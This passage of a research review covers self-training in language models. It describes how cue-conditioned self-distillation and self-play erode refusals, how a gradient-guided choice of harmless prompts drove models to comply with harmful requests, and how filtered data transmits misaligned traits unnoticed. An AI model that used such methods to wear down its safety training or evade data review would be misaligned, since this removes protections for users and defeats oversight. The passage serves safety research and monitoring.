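When the parameters carry over, the effect of each round of training adds to the earlier ones, and the difference from the initial model keeps growing. If training restarts from the initial model each time, the trait starts again at 10% and does not return to its previous level unless the training is strong.

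The experiments on Qwen3-4B-Instruct mostly match this. With parameters carried over, the bliss and lucky traits rose strongly, misanthropy rose moderately, and misalignment hardly rose at all. The traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles earlier instead of the initial model. With restarts, amplification appeared only when Roe and colleagues combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset in each cycle. Even then, the scores stopped rising after the second cycle, so the last column of the table overstates the amplification.

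DPO also did less damage to the text. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became short and repetitive. At first, the models' next-token choices became more varied as the trait grew, so the models weren't just repeating one stock phrase. In three runs with extreme settings, both coherence and variety dropped sharply.

Restarting from the initial model is therefore a plausible remedy, and Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many rounds of DPO build on one another. A restart also discards any useful training done since, which a developer would have to repeat.

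The gap between chosen and rejected answers is usually smaller in ordinary preference training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked whether models supported, opposed or stayed neutral on issues such as immigration. The chosen and rejected answers in standard datasets expressed nearly the same values, and DPO on one of these datasets moved the average probability of any stance by at most 13 percentage points on the three topics they report. Supervised fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Training a small Llama model on real chatbot conversations raised its probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 38 points. When Bhatia and colleagues built preference pairs that differed in values, preference training could also change the model's values, as the formula suggests.

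Ren and colleagues trained a model's parameters in only one experiment, which also used repeated DPO. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters wrote several answers to each prompt, and another language model ranked them by helpfulness. The answers grew much longer than those of a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. But the ranking model may have caused much of this, since telling it to prefer concise answers slowed the growth.

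### Political slant

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, found that political slant grew under plain imitation. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on 1,518 American news articles, with equal numbers from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then trained each new version on articles generated by the previous one, and used a separate classifier to measure the slant of the generated articles.

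Before fine-tuning, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles leaned right and 47.9% were centrist. Training on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%, and six rounds of training on generated articles raised it to 67.6%, after which it levelled off. The centrist share stayed at about a third during the rounds on generated articles, so right-leaning articles mostly replaced left-leaning ones.

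The way the articles were written may explain why this result differs from Roe and colleagues'. GPT-2 wrote them deterministically, so the same prompt always produced the same continuation. If a model is slightly more likely to produce one slant and the program always takes the most likely continuation, the other slant can disappear from the training data. This is similar to the learners who pick the most likely hypothesis. Model size could also matter, as could the kind of trait, since nobody introduced this one on purpose.

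Wang and colleagues argue that the slant is separate from model collapse, because it kept growing under remedies that protected the quality of the text. They also found that the neurons whose changes tracked each problem were mostly different, although such correlations can't establish causation. The classifier used to measure the slant was trained on human journalism, so it may misjudge the increasingly odd text of later generations.

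In a more recent experiment, a single round of training made models more one-sided than their data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on survey questions to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They varied the share of training answers that matched each group. When most of the answers matched one group, the models typically sided with that group even more often than the data did. This happened with supervised fine-tuning alone and with four longer sequences that added DPO, GRPO or both. The effect was weakest in the sequences that ended with GRPO, and having the model reason before answering mostly removed it.

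These answers came from human surveys, not from a self-training loop. But if imitation exaggerated a model's own mixed opinions in the same way, repeating it would compound the effect. The traits that Roe and colleagues planted mostly did not grow, which suggests that this doesn't happen automatically. The format might explain the difference, since a multiple-choice answer depends on a single token, while flattery in a paragraph of advice can depend on many.

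Liu and colleagues also tried to remove slants that models had already acquired. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced answers brought a model back to the middle regardless of its starting slant. DPO on balanced data left the model close to where it was, and the most slanted models needed a clear majority of opposing answers. A developer who wants to correct a slant without restarting would therefore do better with supervised fine-tuning than with DPO, at least on questions the data cover.

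### Self-preference and users' beliefs

A bias can also appear to grow without training. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models repeatedly criticise and rewrite their own work, and measured how much they overrated it. The models' parameters never changed, although Roe and colleagues cite the study as a case of training on a model's own outputs.

According to a human rater, GPT-4 overestimated the quality of its Yoruba-to-English translations by 8.1 points on a 25-point scale before any rewriting and by 14.6 points after ten rounds. Gemini's overestimate rose from 9.6 to 17.6 points. Both models kept raising their scores even though the translations had not measurably improved.

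Selection could produce this even if the models' judgement stayed the same. The program accepted a rewrite only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. Some scores are too high by mistake, and a rule that keeps the highest scores also keeps those mistakes. Xu and colleagues found the same effect when a model picked the best of several translations. With Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters, the overestimate was 8.8 points for a single translation and 20.9 for the one the model scored highest out of 32. Using a larger model reduced the overestimate, as did feedback from a program that could see a correct translation. The basic loop avoids this problem because it never scores or selects answers, but when a self-training method has the model judge its own work, the overrated answers become training data.

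A slower loop could run through people. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn beliefs from human text and pass them on to users, whose writing then trains later models. As Roe and colleagues describe it, the evidence comes from changes in past models and from a simulation that put earlier text in the prompt, so it does not show that the full loop is already operating. If the loop did operate, users might come to prefer the newest model's answers because earlier versions had shaped their views. That kind of preference amplified traits in the DPO runs.

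Such a loop would also include people and models with different biases. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*, a paper on language change, cites a finding that the stronger bias tends to dominate when a chain includes learners with different biases. A restart would help less here, because the next generation's initial model would have learned from text that earlier models influenced.

### A continuous loop with cold sampling

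None of these experiments measured traits in the continuous, cold-sampled loop that improved performance in mathematics. Roe and colleagues report a sampling temperature of 0.8 for their DPO runs but none for their imitation runs, so it is unclear whether the imitation runs had a temperature gap. Wang and colleagues generated text deterministically, which is in effect an extreme form of cold sampling, but they tested a single trait on a small, old model.

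In the simplest case, sampling at a temperature below 1 should exaggerate a trait that most answers already show. Suppose one token decides whether an answer shows the trait, there is only one alternative token, and each round of training fits the model exactly to its samples. At a temperature of 0.6, a trait that starts at 60% would rise to 66%, 76% and 87% over three rounds, while one that starts at 40% would fall to 34%, 24% and 13%. With more alternatives, a trait below 50% could also grow, as long as its token was the most likely.

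Restarting from the initial model would not prevent the effect of sampling at a lower temperature, because a student that copies the sampled answers exactly behaves the same wherever it started. In Li and colleagues' experiments, text transferred mathematical skill to a fresh copy of the starting model. If text can transfer traits equally well, restarts would stop the accumulation seen under DPO but not the effect of lower-temperature sampling.

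The actual mathematics runs are harder to predict because they never came close to an exact fit and the temperature gap closed before the end. Mathematics problems also leave little room for flattery or political opinions, so any change in those traits would have to come through parameters that different kinds of answers share, and it could strengthen or weaken them.

Measuring this would require little beyond the existing runs. Researchers could test Li and colleagues' saved models from before, during and after training on Roe and colleagues' questions about sycophancy or misanthropy. A run with equal temperatures would show how much the traits drift by chance. As in the mathematics tests, researchers would also need to test the starting model at several evaluation temperatures for comparison.

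## How safety training can wear away without harmful data

Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests, usually late in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that a model can lose this behavior while training only on its own responses, even when those responses start out safe. They call this progressive misalignment, because the model becomes more willing to help with harmful requests as training continues. They used cue-conditioned self-distillation, in which the learning signal comes from a remark added to the prompt rather than from temperature or truncation.

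### A harmless remark, copied repeatedly

The experiment started with 14-billion-parameter models from the Qwen3 and Phi-4 families and 20 harmful requests that both models refused or answered safely. The teacher received each request together with a short remark, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". The student was the same model but received only the request. Each step used one request and one response, and the updated model became both teacher and student for the next step.

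Neither remark asks for anything harmful. When the researchers added either remark to the untrained models' prompts, the models complied with harmful requests about as often as before, or less often. A third remark, "Do not help with my request", served as a control.

The tests used two sets of harmful requests that did not include the 20 from training. SORRY-Bench measures how many of its 440 requests the model complies with, and StrongREJECT grades how harmful the responses to its 313 requests are, from 0 to 1. The effect was strongest when the teacher wrote the responses and the remark was "Excellent". Compliance on SORRY-Bench then rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 after six passes through the 20 requests (120 training steps), and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 after four passes (80 steps). When the student wrote the responses, "Excellent" raised compliance to between 47% and 57%. With the control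 remark, compliance stayed about the same or fell.

These figures describe the worst point in each run. The researchers chose the checkpoint that scored highest for harmful compliance on a smaller set of validation questions, excluding any that wrote nonsense more than 5% of the time. They applied the same rule to the control, and even its most compliant checkpoint was about as safe as the original model. Longer training turned the answers into nonsense, such as the remark repeated over and over, so a model is both fluent and harmful only temporarily.

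A model can also comply with a harmful request without giving dangerous help. One of the trained Qwen3 models complied with 88% of the SORRY-Bench requests but averaged only 41% on StrongREJECT. Still, a developer who tested only school mathematics and instruction following would miss the loss of safety, because the models did as well on both as before.

Larger models generally lost more of their safety training. Across six Qwen3 models, compliance fell in the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) and rose by 64 points in the largest (32 billion). The smaller models complied more often to begin with, so they had less room to get worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also suggest that larger models respond more strongly to context, so the same remark shifts their probabilities further.

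### Which prompts cause it

Replacing some of the 20 harmful requests with harmless ones, such as asking how many days are in a leap year, did not reliably prevent the effect. The table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench after training with "Excellent", based on one run per setting.

| Training requests | Qwen3, teacher writes | Qwen3, student writes | Phi-4, teacher writes | Phi-4, student writes |
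|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 31% | 31% | 26% | 26% |
| 15 harmful, 5 harmless | 88% | 49% | 99% | 79% |
| 10 harmful, 10 harmless | 84% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| 5 harmful, 15 harmless | 72% | 14% | 90% | 75% |

In preliminary tests, random harmless prompts alone did not cause the effect. But some harmless prompts can, so checking that every training prompt and answer looks safe is not enough to rule it out.

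The remark doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. In a more realistic version, a second language model played a friendly user, with instructions to be positive and to accept refusals. Qwen3's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. In some of these runs, the simulated user commented after seeing the student's answer, and it would have praised a harmful answer as readily as a refusal. That praise could explain part of the rise, but compliance rose most in the runs where the user spoke before the answer and only described how it liked explanations to be written. A request for clear explanations may itself make the model more likely to explain than to refuse, even when the user welcomes refusals.

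### How a small shift could compound

The proposed explanation starts from a finding in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its responses to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, begin its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

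A response that starts as a refusal tends to continue as one, so safety training can succeed by changing little more than the first few tokens. The training data rarely include responses that start to comply and then refuse, so safety-trained models often continue a harmful answer once its first few tokens are in place. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that their training wears away this opening in four steps:

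1. The remark slightly changes the teacher's probabilities for the first few tokens.
2. The student copies the change and now shows it without the remark.
3. The student becomes the next teacher, and the remark shifts its probabilities again.
4. Openings that lead to refusals eventually become unlikely, and the rest of the response follows the new opening.

To estimate how quickly this could happen, suppose a model opens its response by complying 1% of the time, and the remark raises the logit of that opening by 0.5 relative to refusing. If the student copies the teacher exactly in every round, each round adds another 0.5.

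| Rounds | Teacher updated every round | Teacher frozen at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 11% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 60% | 1.6% |
| 15 | 95% | 1.6% |

Two control experiments support this account. Compliance did not rise when the researchers froze the teacher, and it fell slightly when they instead used ordinary fine-tuning on the 20 safe answers that the original teacher had written. The rise in compliance therefore depends on updating the teacher, much as the growth of traits under DPO depended on carrying parameters forward.

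The researchers also measured how far the trained model's probabilities had moved from the original's. The difference grew during training and was largest in the first few tokens. This is only weak evidence for the explanation, because Qi and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model on openly harmful examples. The pattern may accompany a loss of refusals whatever the cause.

The explanation also has a gap. In the untrained models, the remarks did not make compliance more common, and sometimes made it rarer. If that effect had compounded, the models would have ended up refusing more. So either the remark's effect changes during training, or the remark first shifts tokens that don't yet decide whether the model complies. Phi-4's safe answers suggest how the second could happen, since many open with an offer of help and then turn to a harmless topic. More such openings wouldn't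 count as compliance at first, but they could later make harmful answers easier to begin.

Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning loss that limits how much the probabilities of a response's first tokens can change. If models kept refusing when this loss was added to the recursive training, that would be direct evidence that changes in those probabilities are the likely cause of the lost refusals.

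Even a model whose refusals depend on its first few tokens may carry information about harm much later in its response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that inserting special tokens into a harmful response reveals an internal signal of harm, which gets clearer as the response gets longer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. It has the model assess the request in writing before deciding whether to answer, which spreads the effect of safety training over more tokens so that less depends on the first few.

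### What the basic loop would do to refusals

The remark gives training a direction that bare self-training lacks. Without the remark, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' teacher and student would have had identical probabilities, so the loss and its gradient would have been zero. In the simplest case, the basic loop with sampling at a lower temperature would strengthen whichever response to a harmful request the model already favours, whether refusal or compliance.

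The closest evidence comes from training on majority votes. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trained five small Qwen and Llama models on AMC mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority of 64 samples. They tested each model on three sets of harmful requests before and after training. The rate of harmful responses changed by 6 points or less in 14 of the 15 comparisons and fell by 30 points in the other. In these tests, self-training on mathematics did not wear away refusals.

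When the researchers mixed harmful requests into the training questions, the rate of harmful responses fell in 13 of 15 cases. It rose in one, from 82% to 94%. Khattar and colleagues conclude that training strengthens whichever behaviour dominates at the start. But another model went from complying with 74% of the same kind of requests to complying with none, which does not fit that conclusion.

The program's vote counting could explain the exception. It compares only the last token of each response. Refusals tend to end with the same token, while harmful answers end with many different ones. If 17 of 64 responses are refusals with the same ending and the other 47 each have a different ending, the refusals win the vote. Plain imitation has no vote, so it would not give refusals this advantage.

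Adding 50 harmless, everyday instructions to the mathematics problems had the opposite effect, making all three models tested more willing to comply with harmful requests. The researchers think that training rewarded following instructions in general and that this carried over to harmful ones.

### Safety loss in self-play

Other systems use self-play, in which the model invents tasks as well as solving them. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested one called Absolute Zero, in which a single model writes coding tasks and then attempts them. The model earns one reward for tasks that are useful to learn from and another for correct solutions, which the system checks by running Python code. Absolute Zero therefore needs no outside data, but it does have a verifier.

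Before self-play, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder responded safely to 70.5% of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test. Afterwards it responded safely to 63.5%, a drop of 28 requests. The researchers looked through the tasks and solutions it had trained on and found only harmless code.

They then collected all the correct solutions from the self-play run and fine-tuned the original model to imitate them. This lowered the safe rate further, to 52.25%. The imitation run is closer to the basic loop than self-play is, although it kept only correct solutions. Shao and colleagues suggest that pressure to perform well on the tasks is a main cause of the loss. The comparison doesn't establish that, since imitation may have changed the model more.

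Safety training after self-play reversed only part of the decline in safety. For a related model, training on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers raised the safe rate from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-play.

The losses were larger in models that began with strong safety training. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, trained three small instruct models for 500 steps with Absolute Zero or EVOL-RL, a method that rewards majority answers and novelty. The models refused 96% to 99% of 520 harmful requests at the start and about 70% to 75% by the end. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps.

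This seems to conflict with the mathematics runs by Khattar and colleagues, which also rewarded majority answers. But those runs were half as long and used a quarter as many prompts per step. EVOL-RL's novelty reward could also matter, because it encourages a model to depart from its usual answers, and its usual answer to a harmful request is a refusal. An EVOL-RL run without the novelty reward would help separate these explanations.

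### Anchoring the features behind refusals

Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy, which holds part of the model's internal activity in place while the rest keeps changing. They use transcoders, small added networks that break down the activity in each layer into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, they estimate how much it contributes to a refusal:

$$\alpha = \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x)}{\partial f}\, f$$

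Here f is how active the feature is on request x. The derivative measures how much the log probability of refusing would change if f changed slightly. Features with a high average score on harmful requests make up what the paper calls the safety circuit, which contains 1.2% to 1.8% of all features.

To test whether these features matter, the researchers switched them off in a Llama model. Refusals fell from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing the same number of random features had no consistent effect. The circuit is clearly important but isn't the whole mechanism, since about half of the refusals remained without it.

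During self-play, the training program adds a penalty whenever the circuit's activity moves away from its original values. With this penalty, all three models kept refusing more than 95% of harmful requests and improved about as much on their tasks as models trained without it. The alternative, a separate model that penalised unsafe answers, prevented only part of the safety loss and reduced the gains on the tasks.

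Strengthening the anchor's penalty made one model refuse more harmless requests, and the paper reports only that the rate stayed below 18%. The paper also gives two values for the strength of the penalty, 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. The main result is unlikely to have come from 0.1, because in the paper's own test of different strengths, even 0.5 kept refusals at only about 90%. The anchor is also limited by the choice of features. Anchoring features that produce refusals protects refusals, but it may do little for other safe behaviour, such as warning a user about a risk.

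### Self-generated data can also restore safety

Training a model on its own text can make it safer if the prompts used to generate that text cue it to respond safely. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) added an instruction to harmful requests, saying that the request was harmful and the model should refuse. A frozen copy of the model wrote its reasoning and a response, and a separate safety classifier discarded anything unsafe. *ThinkSafe* then trained the model on the remaining responses with the instruction removed, along with the model's ordinary answers to harmless requests.

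For Qwen3-4B, harmful responses on HarmBench fell from 38.2% to 9.6%. Its average score on four reasoning tests rose from 74.5% to 77.2%, and its refusals of harmless requests rose slightly, from 0.8% to 2.8%. The safety gains may be overstated because the same kind of classifier filtered the training data and graded three of the four safety tests, so the model could have learned what that classifier accepts.

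The instruction was essential. Lee and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B answer without it, sampling five responses per request and keeping a request only if all five were safe. They measured safety as the average of three harmful-response rates and the rate of refusing harmless requests, so lower is better. The average started at 19.6%, then rose to 21.3% without the instruction and fell to 4.5% with it.

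The filter explains much of the difference. If the model answers a request safely half the time, all five responses are safe only 3% of the time. If it answers safely 90% of the time, all five are safe 59% of the time. The filter therefore kept mostly requests that the model already handled well, so the model had little to learn from them.

Lee and colleagues also tried training without a classifier. The student wrote the responses, and a frozen teacher that saw the refusal instruction corrected the student's probabilities token by token. For Qwen3-0.6B, the safety average improved from 48.2% to 28.9% (lower is safer). This is nearly the same procedure as the one that produced progressive misalignment, but with a frozen teacher and a cue that favours refusing. The procedure therefore doesn't determine whether a model becomes safer or less safe. If the teacher kept changing, the shifts from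 a refusal cue might also compound until the model refused harmless requests, so freezing the teacher is a sensible precaution whichever behaviour the cue favours.

Self-generated data can also protect a model's safety during other training. *GR-SAP* (2026) has a model write its own safety examples and mixes them into the data for an unrelated task. This substantially reduced the loss of safety compared with training on the task alone. These methods depend on the model already having some safety training, and the *ThinkSafe* experiments covered only single requests, not long conversations or agents.

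### Would ordinary fine-tuning do as much damage?

Fine-tuning on harmless data from outside the model can also weaken refusals, as both *GR-SAP* and Qi and colleagues note. So a drop in safety after self-training does not by itself show that training on a model's own text is especially risky.

The *ThinkSafe* experiments allow a rough comparison between training on a model's own text and training on another model's. SafeChain, one of the methods Lee and colleagues tested, trains a model on safe responses written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. On Qwen3-8B, it raised the safety average, where lower is better, from 19.6% to 29.4%. Training on the model's own safe responses to the same requests, chosen by the same five-response rule, raised it only to 21.3%. The model's own text did less damage here, though the two runs may have differed in their training settings. This result is plausible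 because text to which a model already assigns a high probability should change it less.

Progressive misalignment differs from this kind of side effect, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same safe answers did not cause it. The drop in safety during self-play is harder to interpret because Shao and colleagues did not fine-tune their starting model on an equal number of correct programs written by people or by another model. If such training also lowered the safe rate to around 52%, the likely cause would be heavy training on code alone, and who wrote the code would matter little.

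## What people can still check and steer

Developers usually follow pretraining with post-training, the stages that turn a predictor of general text into a useful assistant. People apply their judgement in these stages mainly by writing demonstrations for the model to imitate, rating its answers, building verifiers such as answer keys and program tests, and reviewing the training data. Reward-free self-training uses no demonstrations, ratings or verifiers, and hardly any data review.

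Earlier human judgement still has an effect, because an instruct model reflects the demonstrations and ratings used to train it. But during the loop, people choose only the starting model, the questions, the sampling settings, the number of rounds and which saved version to keep.

### Settings that act as objectives

The loss in the basic loop has no term for accuracy, honesty or safety, but each training step can still make any of these more or less common. Let J(θ) be any behaviour that a test can measure, and let g be the average training direction. For a small step of size η, the change in J is approximately

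$$J(\theta + \eta g) - J(\theta) \approx \eta\, \nabla J(\theta)^{\top} g$$

Li and colleagues use this formula for accuracy, but it applies equally to flattery or refusals. The direction g therefore works like an unwritten objective, and people influence it only through the choices they still make.

| Choice | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Whatever the model already tends to write |
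| Questions and prompt wording | Habits that appear in answers to those questions, and others that depend on the same parameters |
| Sampling settings | Likely tokens if sampling is cold, unlikely ones if it is hot and nothing truncates them |
| Number of rounds | The same tendencies, taken further |
| Choice of checkpoint | Whatever the test behind the choice measures |

Prompt wording is easy to overlook. Li and colleagues prompted seven of their nine models to put the final answer in a box. Training never rewarded using the box, but answers that a grading program could extract became more common, partly because fewer responses reached the length limit.

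The choice of questions can matter far more, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed with cue-conditioned self-distillation. Random harmless prompts had not made their models less safe, so they searched for harmless prompts that would. They first defined a measure of how strongly the model prefers unsafe answers to a set of harmful requests:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{|y_i^+|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{|y_i^-|}\right]$$

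Here $y_i^+$ is an unsafe answer from a model that had already lost its safety training, and $y_i^-$ is the original model's safe answer. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps long answers from dominating. For each harmless prompt, the program computed the parameter change that one training step would cause and used the first-order formula to estimate how that change would affect J. It trained the model on the highest-scoring prompts, then ranked the prompts again because the model had changed.

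With the remark "Excellent" added to the teacher's context, compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 31% to 83% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 70% for Phi-4 when the teacher wrote the responses. When the student wrote them, compliance reached 53% and 70%, respectively. Harmfulness scores on StrongREJECT rose less, to at most 24%, so many of the compliant answers gave little dangerous help. The bare loop has no such remark to supply a signal, so the effect may differ in size there. But someone who controls only the list of questions can evidently change how a model responds to harmful questions, even if every question on the list is harmless.

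### What a test of the released model can miss

Companies and government institutes test whether new models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. These tests could give a falsely low result if a little more training would bring out much more ability. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, 300 rounds of self-training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@1 on MATH-500 to 65%, compared with 50% for the original model at its best temperature. The run used four GPUs, about 38 million generated tokens and no reference answers.

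Such a run takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, based on their estimate of the computation per round. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is over four million times higher, so regulators would not detect the change with a rule based on the amount of computation.

This method might be unusually well suited to dangerous subjects, because it needs only questions, which are often much easier to write than reliable answer keys. Checking a laboratory protocol, for instance, may require an expert or an experiment.

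The uneven results make the concern less pressing. In mathematics, only two of the nine models clearly did better than their untrained versions at their best settings, and both were base models. The four instruct models, which are closer to what companies release, hardly changed. The Apple group's gains on code were larger, but its models did not improve reliably on other subjects. None of these experiments measured dangerous abilities.

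Testers can also get some warning without any training by sampling many answers and counting a question as solved if any of them is correct. Before self-training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B at its best temperature solved 61.0% of the problems within 32 attempts, averaged over the six benchmarks. After self-training, it solved 39.5% on the first attempt, so the earlier 32-attempt score would have worked as a rough upper estimate. For most models this estimate would be much too high, but overestimating a dangerous ability is safer than underestimating it.

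Self-training is a poor way to bring out an ability that the model's samples never show. If a model refuses questions about weapons, or has learned to answer them badly, the loop trains it on refusals or bad answers and may make them more common. A tester would have to remove that behaviour before self-training.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework addresses the problem of refusals by calling for capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, even if the company has to train that version separately. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) went further in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download and retrain, they used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model did worse than OpenAI's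 o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both areas.

Training a model specially for tests of dangerous capabilities probably reveals more than reward-free self-training would, since GRPO with an answer key beat self-training on all three models when both used the DeepScaleR questions. Self-training therefore adds little for a lab that already does this special training. It could be more useful to an outside evaluator who can retrain a model and has plenty of questions but few trustworthy answers.

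### Traits that reading the data does not reveal

People can catch visible problems by reading the generated answers before training on them. But in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found that a trait can pass from one model to another through text unrelated to that trait, which they call subliminal learning.

In the main experiment, the teacher was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, instructed to love owls. It wrote 30,000 continuations of number sequences. A filter removed any that contained more than numbers and basic punctuation, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest. They used these to train the student, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano without the instruction, for ten passes. The original model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time, and the student did so more than 60% of the time. Numbers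 from a teacher without the instruction had no comparable effect.

Harmful traits passed through in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write code with security flaws, which tends to make a model give harmful answers on other subjects. This teacher then solved school mathematics problems. The researchers kept only solutions that had the right answer and that another model rated as harmless, discarding 56% of them. A student model trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers to about 8% of neutral prompts such as "hey I feel bored", compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers. Some of its answers recommended murder. When the teacher generated number sequences instead, the rate was about 10%, even though the researchers had excluded 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

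Cloud and colleagues also tried to find the trait in the data. They read the most frequent outputs, asked a language model to classify them, and put the number sequences into a model's prompt instead of training the model on them. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. The trait also failed to pass between most pairs of different models, which is evidence against the numbers containing a subtle reference to owls. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, apparently because they share a starting point.

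Li and colleagues' formula for the expected update helps to explain why a shared starting point matters. If the student has moved by u from that point and the generator by v, training at equal temperatures pushes the student in the direction −F(u − v). A fresh student has u = 0, so a step of size η moves it by ηFv. Suppose the generator acquired its trait in one small training step that reduced some loss L, so that v = −ε∇L. The student's step then changes L by approximately

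$$\nabla L^{\top}(\eta F v) = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\, v^{\top} F v \le 0$$

The quantity $v^{\top}Fv$ is never negative, so L also falls or stays the same for the student, whatever the training text is about. Cloud and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks in general. The result gives the direction of the change but not its size. If the trait has almost no effect on how the generator continues a number sequence, $v^{\top}Fv$ is close to zero and almost nothing passes to the student. The argument fails if the generator and student have different starting points, because the same parameter change no longer has the same effect on behaviour.

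Self-training always meets the condition because the generator and the student come from the same model. But this adds no new danger in the basic loop, where the student starts each round identical to the generator and so already has all its traits. With u equal to v, the expected transfer is zero.

If a developer restarts from the original model to get rid of a trait but keeps training on text from the later one, that text could bring the trait back. This could happen even with solutions to mathematics problems, after a filter had removed every solution that showed the trait. Roe and colleagues' results suggest the effect would usually be limited, because traits mostly held steady or faded after restarts even when the training text displayed them openly.

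Researchers disagree about what causes subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), whose experiments used LoRA, explains it as the student learning a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that produces the trait. If LoRA is essential, loops that update all of a model's parameters would be less exposed to subliminal learning. But Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, so LoRA is unlikely to be the only cause. The effect was less consistent in Qwen and Gemma models, where preferences for some animals did not transfer at all.

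Testing a student model for its teacher's known traits may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up related traits, which a test for the original trait alone would miss. Cloud and colleagues recommend that developers keep records of where their models and training data came from and monitor models' internal workings as well as their behaviour.

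### Testing the model during the loop

If the text can look harmless while the model changes, developers have to test the model itself and keep comparing it with the starting model. If compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.1 percentage points per round, no test would detect the change from one round to the next, but after 300 rounds it would add up to 30 points. Roe and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring every generation against the first model that had the trait.

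Chance limits how small a change such a test can detect. If a model complies with 31% of SORRY-Bench's 440 requests, the measured rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the difference between two independent measurements has a standard error of about 3.1 points. A developer who tests 18 times during a run and accepts a 5% risk of any false alarm across those tests would have to ignore rises of up to about 9 points. With 900 tests, that threshold grows to 12 points. Reusing the same requests and sampling several answers to each would lower these thresholds. The test would easily detect progressive misalignment, with rises of more than 60 points, but could miss a slow rise of a few points.

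Some warning signs can be detected without labels. When a trait grew under plain fine-tuning, the text usually got worse too. Roe and colleagues measured this in several ways, including sentence length, the share of characters that were emojis, and perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token and measures how surprising a text is to a model. Ordinary perplexity can miss repetitive text because repetition is easy to predict. They therefore also had the model score short blocks of each text without the preceding words, so that earlier repetitions couldn't make a block look normal. This check would not have caught the sycophantic models, which stayed fluent.

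Researchers have tried most of the obvious safeguards somewhere, but rarely in the loop that improved mathematics.

| Safeguard | Where researchers have tried it | What they have not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring traits in every generation | Roe and colleagues, in chains of fine-tuned models | What happens to traits in the cold-sampled loop |
| Measuring refusals during training | Abdel Sadek and colleagues, to find the most harmful checkpoint | That the same tests would stop a run in time |
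| Picking a checkpoint with a small labelled test | Li and colleagues, on code | How to choose without labels |
| Keeping outside data | Gerstgrasser and colleagues, with children's stories | That it preserves the gains in reasoning |
| Restarting from the original model | Roe and colleagues, where it mostly stopped trait growth under DPO | That hidden traits stay away |
| Anchoring the features behind refusals | Liu, Fu and Ho, in self-play | That it protects other safe behaviour |
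| Filtering questions by their predicted effect | Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who suggest it as a loose first safeguard | That it catches harmful effects nobody thought to look for |

The labelled test on code was very small. Li and colleagues ran 14 saved versions on 128 problems, with one answer per problem, and fully evaluated only the two best and the last. The standard error is about 4 percentage points when half the answers are correct, so the test can detect a collapse like the one in their long high-temperature run but can't distinguish between versions that differ by a point.

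Any test that decides when to stop becomes part of the objective. If a developer repeats a run with new settings until a sycophancy test looks good, the final model may have improved only on those questions. A second set of questions, used once at the end, would help reveal this.

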